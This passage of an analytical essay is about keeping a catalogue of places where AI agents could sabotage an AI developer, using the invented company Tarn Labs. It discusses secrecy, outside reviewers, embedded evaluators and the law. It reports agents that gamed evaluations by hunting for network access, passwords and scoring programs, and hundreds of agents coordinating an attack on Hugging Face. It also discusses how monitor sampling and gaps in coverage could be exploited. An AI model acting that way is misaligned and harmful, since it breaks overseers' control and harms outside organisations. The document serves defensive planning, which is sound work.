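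Coordination between agents is the closest thing to a pathway that the earlier lists missed. Redwood Research had warned that sharing machines makes it harder to trace what passes between agents, and Anthropic's February report discussed whether one copy of a model could spread bad aims to others. But neither list had an entry for hundreds of agents organising themselves and dividing up an attack. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the three investigators, calls it "an absolutely wild incident". If it surprised someone that close to the subject, other outsiders probably would not have listed it.

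The attack also shows a problem with listing opportunities one at a time. OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that are not apparent when people assess each weakness separately. The shared credential might have seemed a minor convenience, and the impossible tasks a flaw that only made the test less accurate. If Tarn's combined list has 80 entries, there are 3,160 pairs and 82,160 groups of three, far too many for people to examine. Tarn could instead record what access each opportunity would give an attacker, then search for other entries that require that access.

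OpenAI also concluded that a company cannot establish its security invariants once and then rely on them, because several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can create gaps. It recommends that companies continuously use AI agents to try to break their own invariants. This would work well for finding the configuration errors in the table, because testing whether a machine can reach the internet gives the right answer even when all the documents are wrong.

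The incidents are less informative about deliberate sabotage, because these agents were mostly trying to do well on their tests. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of attempts to solve the evaluation, and Anthropic saw no evidence that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own in the three incidents it reported in July. An agent trying to improve its score has reason to look for network connections, passwords and scoring programs, but much less reason to poison the next model's training data or spoil a safety experiment. The absence of those kinds of sabotage here is therefore only weak evidence that an agent with other goals wouldn't attempt them.

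OpenAI took weeks to understand what was happening, even though these agents crashed a service and left tens of thousands of messages. An agent trying to damage the company would have reason to be less conspicuous, and a list based on known incidents will omit anything such agents have done undetected.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers get. This somewhat supports Greenblatt's view that attacks on other organisations are easy to prevent, at least in ordinary use. But developers have to switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do, so a catalogue needs entries for the test environments where they do this.

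## Who should hold the list, and how outsiders can be let in

A finished catalogue would help an attacker as much as a defender, because it lists the weak places, the permissions each attack requires and the records that would reveal the attack. A thief could skip months of working out how the company stores its model weights. A disloyal employee, who probably knows only one team's systems well, could look up how the others work.

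AI agents might also read the catalogue. At Tarn Labs, the invented company, agents search documents and code all day, so one could come across it while doing something else. It would be worse if a copy got into the training data for Tarn's next model, because every instance of that model might then be able to use the contents without opening a file. Tarn would struggle to remove that knowledge from the model.

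The catalogue therefore needs an entry for itself. The entry's invariant is that only named people can read the catalogue and that no training data contain it. The people who administer Tarn's document store or assemble its training data could break this invariant. The access log should show an unauthorised reader, and searching the training data for the catalogue's canary string should find a copy there.

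Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that knowledge of this general kind, leaked in a data breach, helped outsiders reach a model Anthropic had restricted.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and unrepaired faults

Security engineers are usually suspicious of secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, so that only the key has to be secret. Engineers now apply this principle to systems in general. Many people know a system's design, so it will probably leak, and replacing it is slow, while a key is easy to change.

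Much of a catalogue passes this test. Tarn could announce that someone outside the evaluation team recalculates every safety score from a protected copy of the answers, because an agent that knew this still could not alter the copy. Tarn could also publish that its monitors examine a random 10 per cent of agents' actions. An attacker would learn the odds but not which actions would be examined, and an agent that took 20 suspicious actions would still have an 88 per cent chance of having at least one examined. But if the monitors ignored some teams, Tarn would be relying on nobody finding out which teams those were.

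The principle doesn't hold for faults that nobody has repaired yet. Until Tarn fixes the old setting on its shared data folder, the only protection may be that few people know about it. Tarn can't repair 80 open faults overnight, the way it could change a leaked password. If it repairs five a week and two new ones appear each week, clearing the list takes about 27 weeks, and publishing the list on the first day would give attackers most of that time to use it.

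How much secrecy helps depends on how often other people find the same flaws. At RAND's rate of 5.76 per cent a year, other people would find only four or five of 80 secret flaws in the first year, so secrecy would give Tarn a lot of time. But RAND's figure is for members of the public finding flaws in ordinary software. Agents that read Tarn's code every day might find far more, and keeping the flaws from the public would not stop them.

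Secrecy also gives a company an excuse to hide embarrassing facts. In software security, the usual compromise is that whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes it after a set period. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a version of this in the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September 2026, which include time to fix findings before publication. Each open entry in a catalogue should also have a deadline, because an entry kept secret until it is repaired could otherwise stay secret forever.

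Someone outside the company can also judge whether the secrecy is reasonable. METR (2026) read Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and assessed, among other things, whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for the redactions. This gave the public, which still could not see the redacted passages, an outside opinion on whether the redactions were justified.

### Reviewers are targets too

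Each reviewer who takes a copy of the catalogue creates another place it could be stolen from. METR (2026) disclosed in August two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to AI models. One of METR's researchers had been running agents on a personal cloud machine, and a flaw in the researcher's app had silently disabled its login. The attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

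The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive data. More worryingly, METR took a long time to notice. Its staff were used to enormous model usage and to odd error messages during large evaluations. The developer had supplied the credits for free, so there was no bill to question, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

In May, somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a route to a database of unpublished evaluation data. The database was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models but mistakenly included some sensitive material. METR took the service down after the warning and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent security researcher then reported. METR believes that the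 attackers found nothing and that neither incident exposed sensitive information to them.

METR has since hired a security lead and begun regular threat-modelling reviews. It classifies its data by sensitivity, and a developer's catalogue would belong in the top category, alongside information about companies' training processes and internal incidents. Because METR works with several developers, one break-in could expose the weak points of more than one company.

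It would be safer for reviewers to read a catalogue on the company's own machines and take no copy away. But the company can then see what they read, and its staff may work out what the reviewers suspect before the review is finished.

### What strict security costs

Tightening security everywhere would slow down safety research. Much of that research involves testing the newest models, for instance to see whether a monitor catches them misbehaving. Every extra person or agent with access to those models adds risk, so under strict security fewer researchers would have access, and they would need more approvals and face limits on what they could run. Research into models' internal workings could suffer particularly badly, because it may require exporting large amounts of data from the cluster where the weights are stored.

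Suppose a safety researcher at Tarn runs experiments that take a day each, and each depends on the result of the last. The researcher can run 250 experiments in a year of 250 working days, but only 83 if each one has to wait two days for approval. The researcher could fill some of the waiting time with other work, but the project would still take three times as long.

This is a good argument against restricting everything equally, but a weak one against strict security around a few critical systems. With a catalogue, Tarn can see where strictness matters. Write access to approved training data might need a second person's agreement every time, while reading last year's test logs might need none.

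The same trade-off applies to the catalogue itself. An engineer can't repair a script without knowing what is wrong with it, so the owner of each system has to see the entries for that system. Somebody also has to see the whole list to spot weaknesses that agents could combine. Tarn could limit the whole list to a small team and show each owner only the entries for their own systems. It would then have to protect the team's copy better than any other.

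### The case for joining a company

Anyone who wants to help write such a list has to decide where to work. The table compares company staff, *partial insiders* and outsiders.

| | Company staff | Partial insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Can look up code, settings and permissions, though perhaps only for their own team | Whatever their agreement allows, while it lasts | Public documents, accidental disclosures and conversations |
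| Independence | Low, since their pay and often their shares depend on the company | Varies; the company usually chooses them and can refuse to invite them again | High, unless they hope for access later |
| Speed | Can start a repair on the day they find a fault | Slow to begin, because the two sides must agree on terms | Can start at once, but must persuade the company to act |
| Right to publish | Need the company's permission | Often subject to redactions, and sometimes to approval | Free to publish, but with the least to reveal |

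There is a strong case for joining a developer to catalogue sabotage opportunities, because employees can look up the settings. An outsider also has to reach the right engineer and persuade someone busy to act on a recommendation, while an employee may be able to walk over and ask for a permission to be changed. Employees can use unreleased models and much more computing power, and they learn which rules their colleagues actually follow.

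One objection to having employees hold the list is that they have a conflict of interest. They may own shares that lose value if they publicise a serious weakness, and they may have to stay for years to receive some of those shares. Friendships can also influence their judgment, and people's views tend to move towards those of the colleagues they talk to every day. Even an honest engineer might come to think that a familiar risk is acceptable.

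Employees also can't publish freely, and the restrictions may outlast the job. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. In October 2026, it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni reports that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and frightened staff are less likely to mention a forgotten exemption to a visitor.

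Employees also see only one company, so they can't easily tell whether a fault at Tarn is unique to Tarn or common to every developer. Partial insiders can sometimes make that comparison. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies supplied their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, and each company approved which of its non-public facts could appear in the public report.

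One more employee might also make little difference, because many people apply for safety jobs at the leading companies and the next candidate might do nearly as well. Far fewer people do this work from outside.

These objections are mostly about what the public would learn, and they don't show that employees would write a poor list. Companies should have employees compile the list, then have someone without shares in the company check it.

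### Which parts of an employee's position a reviewer needs

An employee's position combines many things that a company could grant separately: access to code and models, computing power, conversations with staff, influence over decisions, shares and a duty of confidentiality. A reviewer checking Tarn's permissions needs to read the settings but not change them. With read-only access, the reviewer would be less dangerous than an engineer who can see the same parts of the system, because someone who stole the reviewer's account couldn't edit anything.

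David Rein's three weeks testing Anthropic's internal defences show one way to share the results. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received the full 26-page report, only some staff at METR, the reviewing organisation, received a redacted version, and the public got a short account.

An unpaid reviewer can still depend on the companies it reviews. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and *tokens*, the units in which developers measure model use, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A company that dislikes a report could invite somebody else next time. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged a similar pressure when they reported on the Hugging Face attack. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in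 drafting and redacting the report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". At the end of the month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which developers agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The accord did not specify how the reviews should work. Evaluators published an open letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, that asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions.

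The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

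One idea under discussion was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make it harder for them to carry secrets to a rival, but it would also remove much of the advantage a partial insider has over an employee, which is being able to compare companies.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators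 get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

Anthropic had already named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the evaluators' open letter opposed embedding firms that have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but it has more to lose than METR if it reaches a conclusion Anthropic dislikes.

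OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table lists the arrangements with a defined subject at both companies.

| Assessor | Company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Some information off limits; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
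| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Four months; pre-approved staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misalignment in the largest reinforcement-learning run, and probably a test of monitoring | One selected run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks; pre-approved models, documents and staff |
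| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Several critics thought this fell short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could in many cases choose which staff the assessors spoke to and approve the members of their teams. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was pleased in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily admitted credible organisations, but agreed that it had not kept the promise.

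Limits on assessors' conversations with staff matter a great deal for a catalogue. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Half-finished migrations and ownerless scripts are more likely to come up in chat than in official documentation. The engineer who knows about them may not be on the list of approved contacts, because whoever writes that list doesn't know what the engineer knows. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

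The agreements let assessors explain some of what they could not find out. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly describe the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

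None of these assessors has the stated task of listing sabotage opportunities. METR's planned test of OpenAI's monitoring may come closest, since it should uncover specific places where the monitoring fails. METR's team at Anthropic probably has enough access to check a catalogue if Anthropic shares one.

### What the law requires

Some laws require developers to disclose how they manage the risks of internal deployment, though developers do not have to publish a catalogue. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide to writing risk reports, compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

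SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, have nearly the same wording on this subject. Both require developers to publish a framework, redacted where necessary, that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Before using a model extensively inside the company, developers must review whether their safeguards are adequate. They must also report on the risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. SB 53 also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

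Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards. A company has to describe its plan and follow it, so a vague plan is easier to comply with than a specific one. Tarn could truthfully say that it restricts access to training data by role, whether three people or 300 agents could write to the folder.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable models, but it doesn't specify whether internal use counts. The Code of Practice does cover a company's own use of a model, and it requires protection against insider threats, including sabotage and self-exfiltration by models. Signatories must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and describe all their security measures. Companies that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

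The Code therefore requires more of what a catalogue contains than either American law does. But it requires a description of every safeguard, not a list of the places where safeguards are missing. To get that list, the regulator would have to ask which permissions each internal agent has and who last checked them.

Incident reports may reveal more, because they start from something that went wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is a claim from one side of a lawsuit, but if it is even partly right, regulators could use the incidents to check whether a company's catalogue includes the places that have already failed.

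### A confidential annex

The guide also proposes splitting each report in two. Companies would describe their protections against disloyal staff in a confidential annex for regulators, because details of access rules, monitoring and staff vetting could help a malicious employee. Companies rarely publish the results of *penetration tests*, in which they pay people to attack their systems, for the same reason. The material on misbehaving AI would go in the main report, which is more suitable for a public summary.

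An annex is a good idea, but separating human threats from AI threats is awkward. An overly broad permission on Tarn's training data could help a disloyal engineer as much as a misaligned agent, so publishing it under the heading of AI misbehaviour would defeat the purpose of the annex. The guide partly accounts for this by saying that companies should consider what misbehaving AI systems could learn from their reports when deciding what to redact. Dividing the material by how specific it is and whether the fault has been fixed would address both kinds of attacker.

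| Part of the catalogue | Who could hold it |
|---|---|
| Pathways, invariants and the number of open entries | Anyone |
| Repaired entries | Anyone, after a delay |
| An open entry | The owner of the system, the catalogue team and embedded reviewers |
| The whole list, with links between entries | The catalogue team, and embedded reviewers on company machines |
| A summary of open entries and of safeguards against staff | The regulator, in a confidential annex |

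The delay before publishing repaired entries matters because other companies may have the same flaw. If Tarn found a flaw in a widely used package service, it would have to tell the maker and give other users time to install the fix. The annex should stay a summary because a regulator that held every company's full list would be a more attractive target than METR.

Outsiders could use the number of open entries to follow a company's progress without learning where its weak points are. Tarn might report 80 open entries, 30 of them more than three months old. A company could keep its total low by not looking very hard, so it should also publish how many systems it has examined and let an embedded reviewer confirm the figures.
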